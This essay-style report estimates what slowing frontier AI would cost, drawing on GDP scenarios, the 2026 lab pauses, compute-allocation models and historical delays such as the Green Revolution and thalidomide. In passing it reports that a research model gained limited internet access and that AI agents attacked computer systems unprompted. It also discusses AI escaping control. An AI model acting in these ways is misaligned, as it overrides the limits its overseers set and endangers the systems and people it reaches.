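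The table applies this to the scenarios for 2030, assuming that each gain stays at its 2030 level and the economy at its present size of about $34 trillion. The last column covers a narrower delay, in which people keep adopting AI as fast as in each scenario but for a year have only the models available in mid-2026.

| Scenario | Yearly gain | Cost if all gains come a year late | Cost per American | Cost if only the gains from newer models come late |
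|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% of GDP | $0.5 trillion | $1,600 | $0.2 trillion |
| Substantial | 8.3% of GDP | $2.8 trillion | $8,100 | $1.8 trillion |
| Extreme | 32.4% of GDP | $10.9 trillion | $32,000 | $9.1 trillion |

The rough figures in the last column assume that the range of tasks and the gain on each stay at the levels Korinek and colleagues estimated for mid-2026. On that assumption, existing models would provide 70% of the modest gain but only 16% of the extreme one. Existing models can do many tasks that few people use them for yet, so the assumption probably overstates how much of the gain depends on newer models. On the other hand, people might adopt AI more slowly if it stopped improving.

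Assuming a constant gain understates the cost of delay if AI keeps raising growth after 2030. If the economy kept growing by 15.4% a year instead of 2%, the benefits would grow faster than the discount rate, so *V* would be infinite and the formula would no longer work. In every year of the boom, a one-year delay would then leave output about 12.5% lower than it would have been without the delay.

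An extra dollar also matters less to people who are already rich, and in the extreme scenario most of the gains would go to those who own the most. Workers' total pay would be only 0.5% higher with AI, so a year's delay would cost them about $0.1 trillion in wages, out of a total loss of $10.9 trillion. The rest would be lost profits and other capital income, some of which workers receive through their pensions.

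## How a slowdown in research becomes a delay in benefits

The costs in the last table assume that a delay in new models delays their benefits by the same amount. In practice, a month's pause in research could delay benefits by a few days, a month or longer. The length of the delay depends on what stops during the pause, whether companies keep adding computers, and how soon people would have used the new models without the pause.

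### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The company explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause did not cover ChatGPT or other products already in use.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to pretraining that model, while the company's other research continues.

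The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put these facts into its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Researchers would lose little time because they can spend the six weeks using existing AI models to improve their methods. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

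Two to three days may be a fair estimate of the delay to distant benefits, such as new medicines from far more capable AI, because much the same advances would bring both the dangers and the benefits. Customers waiting for Anthropic's next model could wait the full six weeks extra. They may wait even longer, because Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Meanwhile, they can use its existing models or a competitor's.

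Some rules would delay progress by longer than the wait they impose, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the proposal's effect using the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland also used to estimate it.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
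|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | 126 days |

Every new model starts helping with research two months late, and these delays add up from one model to the next. Researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, and it is only slightly worse, so the delays don't add up faster. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only major new models, the delay would be shorter. Gould and Bostock conclude that the rule would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. By the same estimates, it would delay benefits by only a few months.

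### Catching up with more computing power

A company can make up some of the time it loses in a pause if its computing power keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a model of a single AI company to show how. The model covers the "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the modeled takeoff lasts 18 months.

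In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. Four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast, so the company's research capacity doubles every year. A company that pauses early therefore misses its least productive months and does the same work later with more computers. If it pauses for δ months, starting in month *z*, the takeoff ends in month *T*, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1).

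| Length of pause | When it starts | How late the takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | at the beginning | 11 days |
| 1 month | month 12 | 22 days |
| 1 month | month 17 | 29 days |
| 12 months | at the beginning | 5.2 months |

A pause near the end delays the last model by almost the full length of the pause, because little time remains to catch up. After a 12-month pause at the beginning, users get the first improved model a full year late, and the delay shrinks to 5.2 months only by the last model.

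If OpenAI had been at the beginning of this period and had stopped all its research for those 11 days in September, its takeoff would have ended about four days late. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic, but for a different reason. In Gan's formula, growing computing power makes up for some of the lost time, whereas most of Anthropic's research never stopped.

If computing power stops growing during a 12-month pause, research cannot catch up afterwards, and everything arrives 12 months late. People who want a pause for safety may also dislike a rapid catch-up, because AI would improve faster than before just as the restrictions ended.

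### Gan's plan to learn first and develop later

An AI company can use its computers to serve customers, to make its models more capable, or to make them safer. Gan assumes that these three uses normally take 45%, 50% and 5% of its computing power. The plan that Gan studies most closely, "learn-then-replay", changes the division in two steps:

1. For up to 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research, and its models become no more capable.
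2. It then develops more capable models exactly as it would have done at full speed, but a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research.

The company therefore spends its extra computing power on safety instead of catching up. Every advance arrives 12 months late, which is as long as Gan thinks the company can wait before a rival overtakes it. In the scenario, the plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes.

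Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, not even the models they already use. Gan puts this loss at 13% of the value of five years of service. The figure is so low because Gan expects services to grow so much that five years of them would be worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. If every month of service were worth the same, losing 30 months out of 60 would remove 50% of the value. I think the two-year loss of 100% is a better guide to how customers would feel.

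Some versions of a slowdown would delay benefits less. Gan calculated the first three rows below. The last row applies Gan's formulas to one of the AI Futures Project's listed options, a pause in which the company uses all its computing power to serve customers.

| Plan | Time without any service | Value lost over two years | Value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare computing power for safety | 30 months | 100% | 13% |
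| Learn for 12 months, then use the normal 5% for safety | 12 months | 51% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then use 40% for safety | 7.5 months | 52% | 4.1% |
| Pause for 12 months and use everything for customers | none | about 25% | about 2% |

During the pause in the last row, customers would be better off than without it, because they would get more than twice as much computing power. By Gan's formula, this is worth 49% more service a month. They would be worse off later, while waiting for better models. So most of the 13% comes from taking computers away from customers rather than from the delay itself. However, this pause would do far less for safety, because safety research would continue at only half its normal pace.

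Many of Gan's inputs are judgements, and Gan describes the results as showing what those judgements imply.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| The same, if outside assessors can cap the risk | 40% | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
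| Time a rival would need to catch up | about a year | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, close to the past trend for training |
| Division of computing power | 45%, 50% and 5% | Gan's assumption |
| Speed-up of research by more capable AI | tenfold by the end | Gan's assumption |
| Improvement in the quality of services | tenfold by the end | Gan's assumption |
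| Risk that a month of normal safety research removes | 8.3% of all later risk | calculated from the judgements above |

The last input matters most for safety, and nobody has measured it. The loss to customers doesn't depend on the 75%, because Gan sets the limit on monthly risk in proportion to it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely would therefore expect the same loss to customers but a much smaller reduction in risk.

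The company could also find computing power for safety by slowing its work on more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the computing power from customers. When it comes from customers, people lose benefits because they can use the models less, even though better models still arrive on time. Slowing development makes customers wait longer for better models, and also for the computers that would have become available to them once development finished.

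Which of these harms customers less depends on how much computing power development uses and how much of it customers could use afterwards. In Gan's main scenario, taking computing power from customers harms them less than slowing development if they could use all the power a slowdown released. But the 2026 accounts of one leading company suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing goes to something other than serving paying customers. At that share, slowing development harms customers less, even if they could use all the power it released.

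### Why poor countries would wait longest

A better model helps people only once they use it, and poor countries have usually adopted new technologies late. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that a technology reached a country 42 years after it was invented, on average. The lag has shrunk to 14 years for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Slow countries got the internet about 6 years after fast ones, and got mobile phones about 8 years after. But once a new technology has arrived, people outside the West still use it only about half as intensively as people in the West.

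*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes that poor countries will be ten years behind in AI. Chatbots have already reached them, but the machines that automate farms and factories are expensive and need reliable electricity and trained staff. They also save less money where wages are low. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 by replacing a worker who costs $65,000, but loses an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, $48,000 because a worker there costs $2,000.

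Latham-Proença's model compares two versions of the same poor country, one that adopts AI at once and one that adopts it *D* years later. Suppose AI eventually raises yearly growth by *B*. Once both versions are growing at the higher rate,

income without the lag / income with the lag = e^(B × D).

If AI raises annual growth by 16 percentage points, a country that adopts it ten years late has about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had, because the lag reduces income by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95. In the model, income per person still rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 after 25 years with the lag, compared with about $108,000 without it.

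The 16 points are the difference between the 2% growth that is normal in rich countries and 18% growth in an economy where machines do all the work, including physical work. Latham-Proença took the 18% from one set of published scenarios and doesn't present it as a forecast. The assumption that the change takes 15 years is a rough guess. With less automation, the same formula gives much smaller losses.

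| Growth boost from AI | Income after a 5-year lag, compared with no lag | Income after a 10-year lag, compared with no lag |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points (machines take over all remaining human tasks) | 45% | 20% |
| 10.1 points (three-quarters of them) | 60% | 36% |
| 5.7 points (half of them) | 75% | 57% |
| 2.5 points (growth of 4–5%, the baseline of Moll and Imas) | 88% | 78% |

In this model, a year of slower research costs a poor country as much as a year of slower adoption, because either one delays the whole boost by a year. With the 16-point boost, a one-year delay would leave the country about 15% poorer at the end of the 25 years. A two-year research delay would leave it about 27% poorer, and the ten-year adoption lag would leave it 80% poorer. The lag is the larger problem mainly because it is much longer than any slowdown Amodei has proposed.

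Faster adoption could also make up for slower research. If governments and donors cut the lag from ten years to eight, a two-year research delay would not make poor countries wait any longer for AI's benefits. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. That estimate also depends on the 16-point boost.

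A research delay may harm poor countries less than Latham-Proença's model implies. Suppose a clinic won't have reliable electricity until 2035. If an AI system that needs electricity becomes available in 2030 instead of 2029, the clinic loses nothing, because it couldn't have used the system in either year. A research delay postpones adoption by its full length only when people are waiting for the technology itself, for example for research to make robots cheaper than local workers. The model assumes that all adoption works this way.

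Poor countries could also use a pause to catch up with existing AI. An International Monetary Fund analysis of Windows computers found that people in poorer countries use language models considerably less. Korinek and colleagues estimate that even in the United States, people in mid-2026 used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could help with. Wider use could therefore bring large gains for some years even if models did not improve.

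### Rivals who keep going

If only some developers slow down, people can get AI from the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones did not, the world might therefore wait about a year for models better than today's and then get them from China, so the benefits would be delayed by about half the length of the pause.

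That would do little for Americans who wanted to use the best models but did not trust a Chinese company with their data. The Chinese government might also keep the most useful models for itself. American firms could lose business permanently, as British electrical firms did in the 1880s.

A rival's progress also limits how long a country is willing to slow down. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to reach an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The delay in benefits under this plan would depend largely on whether China agreed, and could range from a few months to many years.

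### Whether a pause would end investment

According to wolajacy, who argues that a pause would cause a long AI winter, two forces drive AI progress. One is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The other is rapid growth in investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, only Moore's law would remain to drive progress.

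Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much weaker investment would add to the delay. If a company paused for 12 months at the beginning of the takeoff, and its computing power from then on doubled every two years instead of every six months, the takeoff would end about 16.5 months late, compared with 5.2 months if investment kept growing. Progress would not stagnate permanently. The result assumes that AI can already do all the programming and that companies keep the computers they have. If investors left before AI had reached that point, or companies had to close data centres, progress could take far longer to recover.

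There is little direct evidence of how investors would react to a pause. The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s came after AI had disappointed its funders, not after an ordered pause. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period. But early trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than a year. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, investors may have worried mainly that the restrictions would last.

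Investors would probably tolerate a pause with a fixed end date better than one that lasted until someone proved that AI was safe. Nobody knows how to prove this, so governments might keep extending the second kind. Whether companies could earn money during the pause also matters. If existing models stayed in use, companies would still have customers and could even serve them better. Under the strictest version of Gan's plan, they would sell nothing for 30 months, yet the plan relies on their computing power doubling every six months throughout. Investors would have to pay for the new computers without any revenue from sales, so that version is the most likely to cause the collapse that wolajacy fears.

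## What delaying earlier technologies cost

The estimates of what people would lose if AI slowed depend on guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet. The evidence about older technologies is firmer. Economists have estimated what poor countries would have lost if better crops had reached them ten years later, and what people lost when governments slowed nuclear power, genetically modified crops and new medicines.

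### The Green Revolution, ten years late

In the mid-1960s, research institutes in Mexico and the Philippines began giving developing countries high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and maize. The new wheat and rice plants were short and stiff, so farmers could fertilise them heavily without the stalks falling over. In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), Gollin, Hansen and Wingender estimated what delaying this Green Revolution would have cost.

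Countries that adopted the new crops quickly may have grown richer for other reasons, such as better government. Gollin and colleagues therefore used the dates when the institutes released each crop's first improved variety, which were largely outside any one country's control. They compared the yields of 16 improved crops with those of other crops in the same country and year, so anything that affected all crops equally, such as drought or new tractors, cancelled out. Before the first release, yields of the 16 crops followed the same trend as those of the others. Their yields relative to the other crops were 9% higher ten years after the release and 75% higher after forty years.

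Next, they calculated how much each country stood to gain, given what its farmers grew in the early 1960s. Countries that grew mostly rice and wheat gained sooner and more than those that depended on cassava or millet. Incomes in the two groups grew at similar rates until 1965 and began to diverge about ten years later. They used this difference to estimate what would have happened across 83 developing countries if the new varieties had come late or never.

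| Change compared with what happened | 10 years late | 25 years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields in 2010 | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| Income per person in 2010 | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| Population in 2010 | +4% | +10% | +18% |
| Total output, 1965–2010 | −12% | −23% | −29% |

A ten-year delay would have cost the average person $1,273 in 2010 and these countries $83 trillion in total, about a year of world output. Income would have fallen by more than yields because better harvests let people leave farming for more productive work. They also led families to have fewer children, so each worker had fewer people to support. With the delay, the population would have been 223 million larger.

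The delay would also have raised infant mortality in 2010 by about 15%, by a rough calculation from the same results. About five million infants died worldwide that year, nearly all in developing countries, so the delay would have added several hundred thousand deaths in 2010 alone.

These figures are uncertain. The margin of error on the main estimate implies that a ten-year delay would have reduced incomes by about 7% to 26%. Several rice-growing countries, such as South Korea and China, also grew rich through exports and economic reforms, whose effects are hard to separate from those of better rice. The calculation leaves out international trade and environmental damage. Gollin and colleagues also consider the "never" column implausible because somebody else would eventually have bred similar crops.

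### Nuclear power and the coal burned instead

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power stations to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year.

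Most of that $12 billion cost came from air pollution, which killed an estimated 1,100 more people a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the cost of the pollution at $8.7 billion, which implies about $8 million per life. Even the highest estimates of what Germany saved through lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far below $12 billion.

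The study's final version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives a lower and wider range for the cost, €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Such estimates depend on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, which researchers infer from statistics because they can't trace individual deaths to a power station. The cost should shrink as Germany replaces coal with wind and solar power.

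Germany closed working reactors, which is more like withdrawing AI than delaying it. Other researchers have estimated the effect of building fewer reactors. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more if countries had kept building reactors at the accelerating pace of the early years. Lang's figure assumes that this pace could have continued for decades and that the new reactors would have replaced coal and gas, so it is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

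### How growth continued without new reactors

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, draws a more reassuring lesson from nuclear power. None of the reactors that American companies started building after 1978 opened until 2023. Heninger thinks someone who learned this in 1978 would have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, while other industries continued to grow. American income per person roughly doubled over those 45 years.

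Heninger accepts that growth would probably have been somewhat faster with more nuclear power, and he expects a long halt to AI to have a similarly undramatic effect. He also argues that regulation in one country can slow a technology everywhere, because innovation usually happens in a few cities and doesn't simply move abroad when laws change.

The argument is a good answer to people who say that a world without advanced AI is doomed, but a weaker one to people who worry about what the world would lose. Deaths from coal smoke hardly show up in income statistics, so nuclear power's slowdown can look harmless there even if it killed many people. Other industries could also keep growing because coal and gas supplied their electricity. If AI would otherwise have produced most new inventions, as Matthew Barnett expects, other industries would still grow at their usual pace without it, but the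 extra growth would be lost. Americans stopped building reactors partly because of regulation, but also because demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s and high interest rates made large projects expensive.

### Golden Rice and the dispute over who delayed it

Golden Rice is genetically modified so that its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but environmental groups opposed it, and governments have been slow to approve it.

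Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by not having Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. Indians were losing about 2.3 million healthy life-years a year to vitamin A deficiency, and in a pessimistic scenario Golden Rice would have saved about 204,000 of these. They then applied what amounts to the simple delay formula. At a discount rate of 3%, ten years of delay removes about a quarter of the total benefit, or 1.4 million healthy life-years. If the rice had reduced deaths in the same proportion as the other effects of the deficiency, it would have saved about 6,000 children a year.

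They also asked how much harm the government must have feared for waiting to make sense. Waiting gives up the benefits for now, but the government may learn that the fear was mistaken and approve the rice later. In their model, waiting is worthwhile only if

expected harm > (1 − qh / (r + h)) × N,

where *N* is the net benefit of approving the rice now, *q* is the chance that the fear turns out to be mistaken, *h* is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and *r* is the discount rate. With an even chance and an average wait of ten years, the expected harm has to exceed 61% of the benefit, or $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that no evidence supports harm on that scale.

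Their estimate assumes the rice was ready in 2002, but there are good reasons to doubt that. The 1999 version contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, and breeders did not report versions with about twenty times as much until 2005. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the 2002 date "silly". They point out that the institute developing the rice said in 2017 that it still had to breed the trait into varieties suitable for Asia. WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* adds that Golden Rice yielded less than otherwise identical rice in Philippine field trials from 2011 to 2013, and that nobody had yet submitted it for approval.

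In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that regulation had also slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, and each approval is expensive, so breeders had to choose one insertion and cross it slowly into local varieties instead of trying many at once. When that insertion did badly, they lost years. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. If the rice would not have been ready until 2010 even under light regulation, India had lost only two years of benefits by 2012 instead of ten.

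The cause of the more recent delay in the Philippines is easier to identify. PhilRice (2024), the state rice institute, reported that the government approved commercial growing of golden rice in July 2021 and that a court revoked the permit in April 2024. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects on the environment, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The ruling was still in force in December 2025. However, the Philippines had already greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means, so each year of delay probably leads to fewer deaths there than it would in India.

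### The 1962 drug law and thalidomide

In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the law's costs in 1973.

Companies introduced about 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Using a formula fitted to the earlier years, which predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, Peltzman estimated that there would have been hardly any fall without the law. He then used drug sales to estimate the consumer surplus that patients lost on the missing drugs, and subtracted the money they no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

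When the FDA had experts review drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about 30% of them ineffective. This contradicts Peltzman's view that few of the earlier drugs had been useless, because doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them. The number of new drugs also fell in countries without such a law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law may therefore explain the extra halving in the United States, but not the whole fall.

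Thalidomide is the usual example in arguments for caution. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, a company applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data, and it never went on sale. Doctors still gave out samples, and 17 American children were born with defects.

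About 5,000 of the babies harmed by thalidomide were born in West Germany, where the drug was on sale for four years. The United States had about four times as many births, but thalidomide would have been on sale there for less than a year before the warning. If Americans had used it at a similar rate, it would have harmed several thousand babies. A 14-month delay prevented this and deprived patients only of one more sedative.

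Thalidomide led Congress to pass the 1962 law, but Kelsey had already kept the drug off the US market under the old law, which required evidence of safety. The 1962 law added a requirement that drugs work, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it did help people sleep. Kelsey's success therefore does not rebut Peltzman's criticism of that requirement, but it is a good argument against letting drugs go on sale automatically when a reviewer runs out of time.

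It can be hard to tell in advance which drugs are worth waiting for. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its British maker withdrew the tablets because they had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. Wardell was wrong about practolol but right about the type of drug, since related drugs later saved many people after heart attacks.

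A later study compared both kinds of error. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 life-years by getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. Speed clearly helped here, but the FDA achieved it by hiring staff while still requiring the same trials.

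### What made some delays costly, and how AI compares

| Delay | Estimated loss | What people used instead | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Revolution, 10 years (hypothetical) | 17% of income per person in 2010 | older crop varieties | some environmental damage |
| German reactors, closed from 2011 | about 1,100 deaths a year | coal and imported electricity | a small risk of accidents, and some waste |
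| Golden Rice in India, 2002–2012 | 1.4 million healthy life-years, if it was ready | other foods and vitamin supplements | none shown |
| New US drugs after 1962 | like a 5–10% tax on prescriptions | older drugs | ineffective drugs and some unsafe ones |
| Thalidomide in the US, 14 months | very little | other sedatives | several thousand birth defects |

Much of the difference in harm between these delays comes from what people used in the meantime. Other sedatives worked about as well as thalidomide. Coal could generate the same electricity as nuclear power, but burning it killed people. Today's AI models would stay in use during a pause, and they are a good substitute for slightly better models but a poor one for the AI that optimists hope will cure diseases. Patients waiting for those cures would depend on human researchers and existing tools.

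The length of the delay matters as much. Waiting 25 years for the Green Revolution would have cost about twice as much income as waiting ten. Most AI slowdowns that companies have adopted or proposed would last two weeks to two years, far less than any delay in the table except thalidomide's. But Germany's phase-out, the Philippine court ruling and the 1962 law had no expiry date, and the law is still in force. A court that demands full scientific certainty can keep a crop off the market indefinitely, and an AI pause without a fixed end date could also last indefinitely.

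People were also more certain of the benefits of some technologies than of others. The new wheat had already raised harvests in Mexico before India received it, and reactors had run for decades before Germany closed them. Golden Rice had yet to match ordinary rice in the field. Today's AI models have proven uses, but forecasts of their benefits over the next few years differ twentyfold, from 1.6% of GDP to 32%. Delay can still mean losing a lot, since even a modest chance of a huge benefit can be very valuable, but this uncertainty makes it more useful to learn something before going ahead. In Wesseler and Zilberman's formula, if getting an answer took one year on average instead of ten, the expected harm needed to justify waiting would fall from 61% of the benefit to 51%.

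The hardest part of comparing AI with the other cases is judging whether the harm is real. Thalidomide did cause harm, German reactors posed a small risk, and researchers have found no harm from eating Golden Rice. AI agents have already attacked computer systems without being asked to, but AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from thousands of reactor-years of operation, and drug companies can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers. There is no comparable evidence for AI far more capable than today's.

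Kelsey's delay also worked partly because other countries went first. Doctors in West Germany and Australia noticed the birth defects while she was still waiting for data, so Americans learned of the danger from harm done elsewhere. A country that waits for others to try advanced AI could learn about ordinary harms this way, such as fraud or bad medical advice. Waiting would not protect it from an AI that escaped human control, because the damage could spread across borders. If every country slowed down together, none would go first, so researchers would have to discover the dangers by studying the models they already had.

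## Counting the lives lost to waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths but might also kill everyone. His models often favour launching it within a few years, which surprised many readers because he was one of the first to warn of the extinction risk.

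### What one day of delay would cost

The daily figure is accurate, if slightly low. The United Nations projects 63.63 million deaths in 2026, or 174,349 a day, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026). But a day's delay would lead to that many deaths only if AI would otherwise prevent every death, including those from old age.

Some deaths have causes that medicine can do little about. Roser (2021), in *Causes of death globally*, counts 1.24 million deaths from suicide, homicide, conflict and terrorism in 2019, about 3,400 a day. Other people die because they lack prevention or treatment that already exists. Every day around 1,400 young children die of diarrhoea and 1,000 of malaria, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. Clean water, rehydration salts and mosquito nets prevent most such deaths where families have them. These things can be delivered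 without AI, though AI might help.

The table multiplies the length of the delay by the number of lives AI would eventually save each year, without discounting future lives. This estimate holds only if a delay in research delays patients' treatment by the same amount, which it won't if hospitals would have needed that time anyway.

| What AI would eventually do | Lives lost if research is a day late | Lives lost if research is six weeks late |
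|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 174,000 | 7.3 million |
| Prevent all deaths except suicide, homicide and war | 171,000 | 7.2 million |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | 17,400 | 730,000 |
| Prevent a tenth, with half the delay reaching patients | 8,700 | 370,000 |

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones far more capable AI by only two or three days. Even if that AI could prevent every death, postponing it that long would result in 350,000 to 520,000 deaths, compared with 7.3 million if it were postponed by the full six weeks. None of these figures accounts for the chance that AI kills people, which is the main subject of Bostrom's models.

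### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. He assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

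Suppose that launching has a probability *P* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *P* is below 97%. At that level of risk, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, worth 42 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the present 40, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also considers a better life as well as a longer one. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life, launching is better than never launching when

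P < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

| Quality of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk if people live 1,400 more years | Highest acceptable risk if they live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, since everyone alive today will die eventually. Others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a healthy person who plays that game would have been fine without it.

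But average years of life are a poor guide to what people would choose. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Also, the people who want to slow AI mostly want to launch it later and more safely, so comparing a launch now with no launch at all doesn't address their position.

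### When to stop waiting

In the next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The risk *P* falls at a steady proportional rate *k*, and the question is when to stop waiting.

During a year of waiting, a share *m*₀ of the population dies. Each of them loses a chance of 1 − *P* to live for another 1/*m*₁ years. In return, the risk to the survivors falls by *kP*, and they get a year of ordinary life before taking it. The cost and the benefits are equal when

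m₀(1 − P)/m₁ = kP/m₁ + 1,

or, after rearranging,

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to this level. The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same result as a date. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)].

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so *k* is 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. In the model, 21% of people die of ordinary causes during the wait. But average life expectancy rises from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910, because the survivors face a much smaller risk at launch.

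| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

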